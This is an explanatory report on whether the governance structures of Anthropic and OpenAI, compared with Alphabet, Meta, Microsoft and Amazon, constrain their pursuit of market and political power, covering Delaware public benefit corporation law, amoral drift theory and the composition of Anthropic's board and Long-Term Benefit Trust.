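# Do governance structures constrain AI developers' pursuit of market and political power?

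## Which companies are compared, and what would count as a constraint

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them, Anthropic under the name Claude and OpenAI mainly through ChatGPT. Each has a public mission concerning advanced AI and unusual legal arrangements that, its leaders say, prevent profit from overriding that mission. Their competitors include four older technology companies, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models but have conventional for-profit charters. Whether the unusual arrangements change how Anthropic and OpenAI seek customers and political influence is disputed, and much of the evidence comes from comparing their conduct with that of the other four.

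A company's governance structure is the legal form, share classes, boards, trusts and committees that determine who may direct or overrule its managers. Anthropic and OpenAI are "mission-governed developers", meaning their governing documents put a public mission beside or above profit. The other four companies are "platform firms".

### How a company is governed

In an ordinary company, investors supply money in return for shares, most of which carry a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and other managers run the business daily. Directors and senior managers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders before their own. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which shareholders received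 before their yearly vote, describes a typical arrangement. All ten board seats come up for election every year, shareholders can remove a director with or without cause, and the board's role is to represent the interests of "the shareholders as a whole".

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware PBCs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, describes the company's public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. A duty to balance these interests is weaker than a duty to put the mission first, because a board can weigh all three and still choose revenue.

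A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its charter, nobody may take the surplus as profit, and a state attorney general can go to court if the directors break these rules. A nonprofit can still control a for-profit company, most simply by having the right to appoint that company's board.

Companies can also separate voting power from financial stake by issuing several classes of shares, some with many votes and some with one or none. Founders commonly use this "dual-class" stock to sell most of a company while keeping control of it. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Extra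 votes shield founders from investors who want more caution as well as from those who want more profit, and they add no duty to the public.

### The six companies

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders together own a separate company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

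OpenAI has changed its structure twice. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founding statement, by Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues, described a goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (reprinted in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). By March 2019 they had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and that no existing legal form let them raise it while serving the mission. They therefore created a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit, with a cap on what investors and employees could earn (OpenAI, 2019). The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

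Several other rules supported the cap. The partnership's primary fiduciary obligation was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organization's principles. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that this obligation came first, even if it meant losing their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI reserved the right to revise the arrangement "as the world changes".

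OpenAI did revise its structure. News of a plan to end the nonprofit's control broke in September 2024, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI later dropped that part of the plan but still intended to remove the caps on profits. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, chief executive Sam Altman argued in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), but no longer did with many strong competitors. On October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group, and the caps were removed.

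The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values its shares and share rights at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation therefore grows richer as OpenAI does, although its directors may not take that wealth for themselves. Anthropic's Trust, by contrast, has no economic interest, and Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits. OpenAI may follow Anthropic onto the stock market. It filed confidentially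 for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided on timing, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

Alphabet earns most of its money from Google's advertising and develops the Gemini models. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still sit on the board and control about 52% of the votes with less than 11% of the shares, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a director to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, so Page and Brin can decide every board seat if they vote together.

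Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive (Meta, 2026), has more than 61% of the votes, according to PRI's proposal *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. His control comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He owns about 90% of them, according to Open MIC. A proposal to end the dual-class structure failed at Meta's 2026 annual meeting with 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast 61% of the votes against it, about two thirds of the remaining votes supported it.

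Microsoft sells business software and cloud computing, and Amazon runs an online retail business and the largest cloud-computing business. Both have one class of common stock with one vote per share, and neither has a majority shareholder. Dispersed investors elect each company's board, and the managers answer to that board.

| Company | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Public benefit purpose in the charter |
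| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC | The Trust chooses four of seven; the founders' share decides the other three | Yes |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation chooses all | Yes |
| Alphabet | Conventional corporation | Shareholders; Page and Brin hold about 52% of votes | No |
| Meta | Conventional corporation | Shareholders; Zuckerberg holds more than 61% of votes | No |
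| Microsoft | Conventional corporation | Shareholders, one vote per share | No |
| Amazon | Conventional corporation | Shareholders, one vote per share | No |

Anthropic resembles the platform firms in its founder control, since its founders' special share gives them control much as Class B stock does for Zuckerberg. The Trust is the unusual part. The two groups of companies are also linked. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares in Anthropic, as Lichtenberg notes. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and according to Transformer, the October 2025 deal also gave it access to OpenAI's models through 2032 and a promise of $250 billion in spending on its cloud. A supplier or customer of that size can put pressure on a company through contracts, even if it elects no directors.

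### Market power and political power

A company has market power when it can set prices or terms, or shut out rivals, without losing much business. Signs of it include a price rise that few customers leave over, or a contract that forbids customers to build competing products. Companies can pursue it by signing exclusive deals for computing chips, buying competitors, or bundling an AI assistant with software that people already depend on. Fast growth is weaker evidence of market power. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that a poor quarter and blames it partly on several models that users disliked and on a strong rival model. A company whose sales suffer that quickly from a weak product has limited power over its customers.

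Political power is the ability to shape laws, officials' decisions and elections. Its pursuit leaves a partial public record in lobbying disclosures, letters for or against bills, and gifts to super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Access is also visible, as when Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both appeared at President Trump's press briefing after a White House meeting on AI in September 2026. None of this shows whether a company succeeded, since a bill it opposed may die for unrelated reasons. Spending and lobbying are therefore better evidence of a company's political aims than of its power.

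A public mission does not necessarily discourage a company from pursuing market or political power. Managers who believe that their company handles AI more responsibly than its rivals have a mission-based reason to win customers from them and to influence the law. OpenAI says that under its present structure, the mission and commercial success "advance together". When they do, a structure that works perfectly would produce the same conduct as one that does nothing, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the mission, on a reasonable reading, called for the company to give something up.

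### Four questions to ask of every case

The same questions apply to all six companies:

1. Does a rule forbid or require the conduct?
2. Who can enforce that rule?
3. Has anyone used that power?
4. Did the decision cost the company anything?

OpenAI's old profit cap shows why a rule alone is a weak constraint. Investors had signed agreements limiting their returns, and the nonprofit's board, which controlled the partnership, was responsible for enforcing them. In 2025 that board unanimously approved terms that replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares and gave the Foundation its own stake and the warrant. The cap therefore lasted only as long as the board wished to keep it, subject to the attorneys general. Even if fully enforced, it would have done little to curb the search for customers, because an investor who can earn up to 100 times the original stake wants growth for a very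 long time before reaching that limit.

Whether an overseer has used its powers matters because, as Stokel-Walker points out, having a legal right to intervene is different from intervening. An overseer may hold a veto for years but lack the information, time or courage to use it.

The best available way to tell restraint from publicity is to ask whether a decision gave up revenue, customers or influence for the sake of the mission. Refusing a customer who was never going to buy gives up nothing, and a company that delays a product because it lacks computing capacity has shown no restraint. The loss has to be judged as managers could see it at the time, since a refusal may later bring in admirers and new business that nobody expected.

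### The problem of inference

Suppose Anthropic turns down a contract that Meta would have signed. The Trust or the charter may have led the managers to refuse. Or the founders may have disliked such contracts from the start, and created the Trust because of the same outlook. In that case, Anthropic would have refused even without the Trust. We cannot tell from the refusal alone which explanation is right.

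The worry is serious here because the people under the constraints largely designed them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the Trust as the company's own design, and Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this involvement might help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. At OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever announced the 2019 structure while both worked for the partnership and sat on the nonprofit board that controlled it. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This may reduce the influence of money on their decisions, but it is a personal pledge that founders of a conventional company could also make. Mowshowitz expects the founders largely to run Anthropic indefinitely through their special share. If he is right,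 their own convictions are an obvious alternative explanation for any restraint the company shows.

A governance structure can matter even when it is not compelling anyone. Founders who want to forgo revenue may need protection from investors who would otherwise replace them, and the structure can provide it. It can also outlast the founders and bind successors who care less about the mission. And it can affect who joins. OpenAI's 2019 documents carried a warning in large purple boxes that the mission came first, which presumably deterred some investors.

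The evidence that would best separate these possibilities is a case in which overseers stopped managers from doing something profitable that the managers wanted to do. A change of structure under the same leaders also helps, as does a change of leaders under the same structure. OpenAI in 2025 is an example of the first, though competition and the need for capital were growing at the same time. If freedom from investors were enough to produce restraint, we would expect some at Meta and Alphabet, whose founders have that freedom but whose charters contain no mission. If Microsoft or Amazon, which have neither that freedom nor a mission in the charter, made the same sacrifice as a company with a trust or foundation in the same circumstances, there would be little reason to credit the trust or foundation. Six companies are too few for statistics, and they differ in age, products and customers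 as well as in governance.

The absence of a recorded veto does not show that the overseers have no effect, because managers who expect a refusal may never bring the proposal to the board. Outsiders would need internal records or testimony from people who were present to tell whether managers dropped a plan for fear of the trustees or never wanted it.

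## What corporate law and economic theory predict

Delaware law leaves the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) largely free to choose between profit and mission. They may refuse profitable business to benefit the public, or accept it even if it somewhat harms the public, and shareholders will struggle to challenge either decision in court. Their choice depends on other pressures, including those from investors, staff who own shares and rival companies. Scholars who study those pressures usually predict that directors will favor profit, though some warn that they will favor the mission too heavily.

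### The duty to balance

The rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporate law, the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. PBCs follow ordinary corporate law except where these sections add to or change it. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which section 362 defines as a positive effect, or the reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, scientific or technological, among other things, so founders have a very wide choice.

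Section 365(a) requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit, but it doesn't say how much weight each should get. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors could give shareholders' financial interests a third of the weight, or a fifth. They could presumably also give them nine tenths. Only a board that never considered the public benefit would clearly break the rule. OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security issues, where directors must consider only the mission.

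Section 365(b) protects directors who have to make these choices. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is easy to meet, since it is enough that one sensible person could have approved the decision. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. A director with a large shareholding can therefore vote for revenue over mission and usually keep the protection.

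Even directors who fail the test will rarely pay damages. Delaware companies can exempt directors from damages for honest mistakes in their charters, and section 365(c) generally extends this protection to a failure to balance, provided the director had no conflict of interest. OpenAI's charter has such a provision, and Fried and Reiter note that it reduces the financial incentive to sue.

Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must include the objectives the board has chosen for the public benefit, the standards it has chosen for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. A company may commit in its charter or bylaws to publish the report or seek outside certification, but Delaware requires neither. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue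 humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test of such a company comes when the public benefit becomes costly. A board that chooses its own standards can report success before the company has faced that test.

### Who can sue

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, plaintiffs would need 24,097 shares to meet the $2 million threshold. The number depends on the share price on the day of the suit, so if the price rose to $100, 20,000 shares would be enough.

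The $2 million threshold applies only to listed companies. Investors in an unlisted company need a 2% stake to sue. If the company is worth $1 trillion, that stake is worth $20 billion, or 10,000 times the dollar threshold. OpenAI is still unlisted, so only very large investors, or groups of investors, can sue.

Open Casebook explains that conventional corporations have no minimum shareholding for a "derivative" suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. A person with a single share can therefore bring such a suit at Microsoft, but could not sue Anthropic's directors for breaching their duty to balance. Delaware has also widened the minimum-shareholding rule for suits to enforce that duty. The version of section 367 in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits, but the current version covers every type of action.

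Members of the public cannot sue to make Anthropic pursue its mission, because under section 365(b) directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by an AI product could still bring an ordinary claim about the product. Unlike nonprofit law, the subchapter gives the state attorney general no role either. One reason for such a limit is that a purpose like humanity's long-term good concerns everybody. If everybody could enforce it, directors would face suits both for releasing products and for holding them back.

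The people who can enforce the mission are therefore the people whose money it may cost. Shareholders who think the directors are sacrificing too much profit have an obvious reason to sue. Those who think the directors are sacrificing too little would have to pay legal fees for a suit that, if it succeeded, would make their shares less valuable. An advocacy group could acquire standing by buying about $2 million of Anthropic stock. To bring a derivative suit, however, it would have to own the shares before the decision it objected to, and it would then have to overcome section 365(b).

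### The first court ruling

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but its courts did not rule directly on the duties of PBC directors until July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). The shareholders who brought that case lost. Simmerman was one of the outside lawyers who helped design Anthropic's Trust.

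MPower Financing lends to international students who want to study in the United States. In January 2025 it urgently needed cash to meet the terms of its debts. Two investment funds, which already owned about a quarter of its common stock and nearly $109 million of its debt, offered $20 million. In return they wanted to convert the debt into shares at a low price, which would raise their stake to nearly 85%. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the previous funding round in 2021.

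A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Shareholders with more than half of the stock had objected and asked for a vote, but the company never held one. Holders of nearly 30% then sued over the dilution of their shares and the search for a better offer, not over anything related to students.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, the judge, Cook (2026), dismissed the suit and held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) need not get shareholders the best price when they sell control of it. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation must do so, under a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook reasoned that this rule would conflict with PBC directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's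 conduct, and its stated public benefit. He left open whether courts should review these sales more closely than ordinary decisions. The plaintiffs would have lost either way, because they had conceded that the committee was independent and had argued only about money. To show that the directors were uninformed, they needed to allege a failure to consider all three interests.

Cook also treated the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as similar to the test for corporate waste, which is met only if the company received practically nothing for what it gave. MPower had received the financing it needed.

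A shareholder who thought that Anthropic was neglecting safety would face much the same obstacles. The best hope might be to prove that directors had made no attempt to balance competing interests. Cook thought a plaintiff could conceivably show bad faith this way, but added that section 365(c) might block the claim if the directors had no conflict of interest. The shareholder would also need evidence from inside the company, and Cook faulted the MPower plaintiffs for never asking to inspect that company's books and records. A board whose minutes recorded a real discussion of the public benefit would probably be safe.

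### Legal cover for refusing money

The same protection helps directors who want to turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. In Gadinis's view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to control an important forum for public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have taken the buyer's likely conduct into account. Cook's ruling supports this reading.

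Sales of a whole company are rare, though, and in everyday business the directors of a conventional corporation already have similar freedom. Under the "business judgment rule", courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that some scholars consider the public benefit corporation (PBC) form nearly redundant for this reason.

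The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, discuss Martin Shkreli, a pharmaceutical executive whose company raised the price of a drug fifty-fold. Shkreli claimed that Delaware law obliged him to maximize shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think he could easily have refused to raise the price by arguing that the damage to the company's reputation would be disastrous.

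Alphabet's or Microsoft's directors could turn down a dangerous contract on similar grounds. They would need such grounds because, according to a Delaware precedent that Cook quotes, directors of a conventional corporation may consider other people's interests only as a means of serving shareholders. PBC directors can refuse a contract even if they believe that refusing will make shareholders poorer in the long run. But conventional corporations' directors can usually find some long-run benefit to shareholders in behaving well, so the statute alone gives little reason to expect Anthropic and OpenAI to treat customers or officials differently from the platform firms.

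### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of publicly traded companies to become indifferent to the harm they cause, even when most of their shareholders dislike that harm. Their argument begins with a company that can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. The dirty option is worse for society, because $150 minus $60 is $90. Each shareholder gives the harm some weight between 0 and 1, written λ, but only when that shareholder feels responsible for the decision. In a vote, a shareholder will choose the clean option if

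100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means that λ must be greater than 5/6. Suppose that every shareholder cares this much, so that the company would stay clean if they voted.

Now suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the company and announces that, after winning a majority, it will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. Each small shareholder knows that their few shares will not decide the outcome. If the bid succeeds, selling at $120 is better than being forced out at $110. If it fails, the shareholder can sell at $120 and buy back at $100. Selling is better in both cases, and nobody feels responsible for the result, so everyone sells. The bidder then makes the company dirty and gains $30.

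Takeovers can turn clean companies dirty but not the reverse, because a buyer with a conscience would have to pay $150 for the dirty company, which would be worth only $100 after being cleaned up.

Hart and Zingales think this mechanism has weakened. American courts have made it very difficult for bidders to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Companies also use "poison pills", defenses that in practice oblige a bidder to win a shareholder vote, in which shareholders who object on moral grounds can vote against the bid. Hart and Zingales still expect some drift because, in their view, many directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximize the share price.

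Takeovers are an even smaller threat to the companies compared here. The founders' votes and the Trust protect Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and founders can block a bid for Alphabet or Meta. Microsoft and Amazon have no such protection, but few bidders could afford them. If AI developers drift toward profit, the cause must be something other than the threat of a takeover.

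Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued that AI companies' need for large investments exposes them to amoral drift, in which profit displaces a company's social purpose. Writing in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him, he concluded that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". According to Board Agenda's summary of his article, a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of executives as well as investors. Tallarita allowed that a watertight governance structure might be possible.

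In an earlier paper, *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Tallarita and his Harvard colleague Lucian Bebchuk questioned companies' promises to look after workers, customers and communities. Fried and Reiter summarize the paper as arguing that directors put shareholders first whatever the company has promised, because investors appoint them and their pay often depends on the share price. This applies directly to Microsoft and Amazon, but less well to OpenAI, where a nonprofit appoints the board, and to Anthropic, where trustees with no financial stake choose the majority. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed who appoints the directors, but they have done less about the second incentive, the pay and shareholdings of the people who run the business.

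*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concentrates on that second half. It argues that Anthropic and OpenAI designed their structures to hold back investors but also gave large financial stakes to employees and suppliers they cannot easily replace, whom it calls "superstakeholders". A shareholder who dislikes the board's caution can only sell, sue or vote, while a team of leading researchers can leave for a competitor and a cloud provider controls computing power the company needs. When OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft in November 2023, the board gave way within days. Staff may have had motives besides money, such as loyalty to Altman, so the episode is clearer evidence of their power than of their reasons for using it.

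### Overseers who do too much

Fried and Reiter agree that overseers may give in to the profit motive, but they also worry about overseers who use their powers badly. They count only three companies in which self-appointed guardians of a mission could override investors whose interests conflicted sharply with it: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

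When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power to protect the brand's "social mission". The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the board's decision cost investors money and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

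Fried and Reiter see the dismissal of Altman as a second case of this kind. Three companies are far too few to estimate how often overseers fail, and an ice cream license has little in common with the release of an AI model. The Ben & Jerry's case is evidence against a strict version of amoral drift, in which overseers never resist. It also shows that a board can use its legal powers and still lose if the other side controls the money and the operations.

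### Foundation-owned firms and earlier PBCs

Supporters of mission governance can point to large, successful companies controlled by foundations, such as the brewer Carlsberg and the best-known example, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied such firms in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021). According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, this research has found the firms relatively successful at making money, and scholars think foundation ownership helps a company resist short-term pressure for profit or keep to its founder's purpose.

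Hansmann and Thomsen find that foundation-owned firms are better at keeping profit motives from taking over management when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers. They also find that such firms do well when those directors see themselves as "virtual owners" of the business. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to develop this attachment, since they serve one-year terms and two had already left by the time the chapter was published. OpenAI's problem is too little separation, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

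Fried and Reiter reject the comparison with Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to fund medical research, hospital work and humanitarian causes, so it needs the company to earn money. The Hershey Trust, which has about 80% of the votes in the American chocolate maker, similarly needs profits to support a school. Neither mission is likely to require the company to make less of its product, whereas a mission to make AI safe may require a company to withhold a profitable model. Bosch and Patagonia also have mission-minded controllers, but they have no outside investors whom those controllers might disappoint.

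This argument seems right about what the success of these Danish foundation-owned firms can prove. A foundation can own a profitable company for generations and let managers invest in projects that take decades to pay off, but that isn't evidence that a foundation will make a company give up customers. OpenAI resembles Novo Nordisk more closely than the contrast suggests. Its Foundation owns a large share of the company, and the Foundation's directors decide how to spend the proceeds, which Fried and Reiter acknowledge may make them less willing to sacrifice profit. To that extent, the Danish experience suggests that the Foundation will be a patient owner with a strong interest in growth.

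The record of earlier PBCs is also of limited help in predicting how AI developers will behave. ABC News lists only a few that are publicly traded, including the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, and all are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Veeva went public as a conventional corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, so its conduct before and after can be compared, but the legal form might not explain any difference, because companies that choose to convert may already intend to behave in the way the new form allows. Directors of companies that sell glasses or business software also seldom have to choose between a large profit and the public's safety.

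### Competition with a less careful rival

A company that wants to be careful has to consider what its competitors will do. Hart and Zingales show that whether competition drives out good behavior depends on the kind of competition. Suppose a company can make 100 units of a product, at a cost of $6 each with a dirty method or $8 each with a clean one, and that the dirty method does $250 of harm however much the company makes. At a market price of $10, the dirty method earns $400 and the clean one $200. Staying clean therefore costs $200, and shareholders will vote for it if they count each dollar of harm as more than $0.80 of lost profit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean method loses money, so the clean choice is to shut down. Shutting down means giving up only the $100 that the dirty method would now earn, so shareholders will vote for it if they count each dollar of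 harm as more than $0.40 of lost profit.

Perfect competition can thus reduce the profit a company gives up by behaving well. Hart and Zingales note that the calculation leaves out any value that managers and workers place on keeping the company in business. This omission is serious in AI development, because founders who believe their company has a historic task will not treat closing it as a loss of $100.

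The result changes when there are only two companies, A and B, selling identical products to customers who always choose the cheaper one. B has already chosen the dirty method. If A stays clean and has higher costs, it loses the whole market to B, which may do a great deal of harm. If A also goes dirty, it makes money and may do somewhat less harm than B would have done. Hart and Zingales do not solve this case, but they ask whether it is acceptable to do bad things if others would do them anyway.

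Whether a careful AI company (A) reduces harm depends partly on whether it replaces a less careful rival (B) or adds to it. Suppose B would do $60 of harm and A would do $40. If A takes all of B's customers, harm falls by $20. If both operate at full scale, harm totals $100. The economic model assumes that being careful raises costs and that customers do not care about it. But banks and hospitals may pay extra for an AI system that makes fewer dangerous mistakes, which could let A keep its customers without copying B.

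Fried and Reiter expect AI to resemble the two-company case. If one or two companies have overseers and the rest do not, they argue, the rest will rush to take whatever business the overseers turn down. Engineers may also take a canceled project to another company or found a new one. On this view, refusing business hurts the company that refuses and does little for the public. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* report on a change that Anthropic made in February 2026. According to the report, Anthropic had previously paused development of models that it could classify as dangerous, but said that it would stop doing so when a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

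### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's founders go further and treat commercial success as necessary to the mission. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside counsel when it designed the Trust, describe the founders' belief that AI safety and profit go together. They write that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in "technical development and commercialization".

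The reasoning behind this belief can be set out in four steps:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. The companies with the most capable models have the most influence over how the technology develops, because they can study its dangers first and competitors copy what they do.
3. Staying among those companies takes huge amounts of computing power and scarce researchers, which only large revenues or large investments can pay for.
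4. A company that wants AI to go well should therefore seek customers and investors.

A similar argument applies to politics. Lawmakers are more likely to listen to a leading developer than to a small laboratory, so a company that wants good AI laws has a reason to seek access and to spend money on elections.

The first step is less certain than it looks, because a new competitor can make the others hurry and so help create the race it gives as its reason for taking part. The second may hold only for some safety practices, since rivals will copy a cheap precaution more readily than an expensive one. The third seems hard to dispute at present. The fourth follows only if the good a company does with its influence outweighs the harm its growth adds.

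Even if the argument is correct, it makes the mission a weak limit on growth. When overseers question a profitable deal, managers will reply that the revenue pays for safety research and keeps the company ahead of less careful rivals. Managers can say this about almost any deal, and it becomes more persuasive as competition gets tougher. The argument also sets no limit on the company's size, because a company with a third of the market could always shape the technology more with half of it. Novo Nordisk's foundation needs profit to fund its charitable work, and on the founders' theory Anthropic needs profit for much the same reason. The severe conflict that Fried and Reiter expect between mission and investors would then arise only occasionally, and managers would have good arguments for denying it.

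Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that it justifies growth only as a means, and that overseers can check whether that means is working. Overseers can ask how much of the new revenue goes to safety, whether competitors have copied the company's precautions, and whether a particular customer will use the model to do the harm that the company exists to prevent. Trustees who own no shares are better placed to ask these questions than managers whose fortunes depend on the answers. Overseers can also set limits before anyone knows how much money a given refusal would cost.

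Outsiders can check the reply against a company's behavior. A company that wanted market share only for the sake of safety would sometimes turn down customers whom its rivals then accepted. If it wanted political influence for the same reason, it would use some of that influence to support laws that restricted its own business along with everyone else's.

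## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can question a profitable deal but cannot cancel it themselves. They can choose and remove four of the company's seven directors, and the board can overrule the managers. The seven co-founders control nearly every other shareholder vote. Outside investors, who supplied most of the money, can win a vote only when the founders agree with them or disagree among themselves.

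### The Trust from 2023 to the stock market listing

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said five trustees would at first choose some of the directors and eventually a majority. Their power comes from a special class of stock, now a single Class T share. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026.

The Trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's directors, but only three of those seats were filled on October 7, 2026, shortly before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the board on that date. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former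 White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

For more than four months, the Trust had elected only three of the six sitting directors, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. The trustees could have appointed another director at any time and gained the majority they were entitled to.

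The Trust also had a vacancy at the time of the listing, with four trustees for five places. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic announced in July 2026, led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who joined later, had also left by October.

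Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership supports this view. Anthropic puts AI safety first in its prospectus among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have, but none of the four current trustees has made a career in the field. One of the first trustees, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, had. The current trustees may be well able to judge a military contract or an election donation, but they would have to rely more on Anthropic's staff to judge whether a model is dangerous.

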